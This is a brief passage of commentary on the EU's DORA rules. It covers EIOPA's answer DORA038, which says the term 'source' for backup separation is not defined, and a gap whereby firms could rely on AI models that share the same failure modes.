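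The wording doesn't make clear what a firm must separate its restoration system from. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, was asked whether the "source" is the live system or the place where the copies are stored. Its official answer, *DORA038*, is that DORA doesn't define the term. A firm that separated its restoration system only from the live one might still run it under the same administrator as the copies.

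None of these rules sets a maximum rate of failure on demand or requires a drill without the usual logins and AI assistants. DORA's separation requirement applies to the systems that restore data, so a bank could meet it and still switch from one AI model to another that makes the same mistakes.
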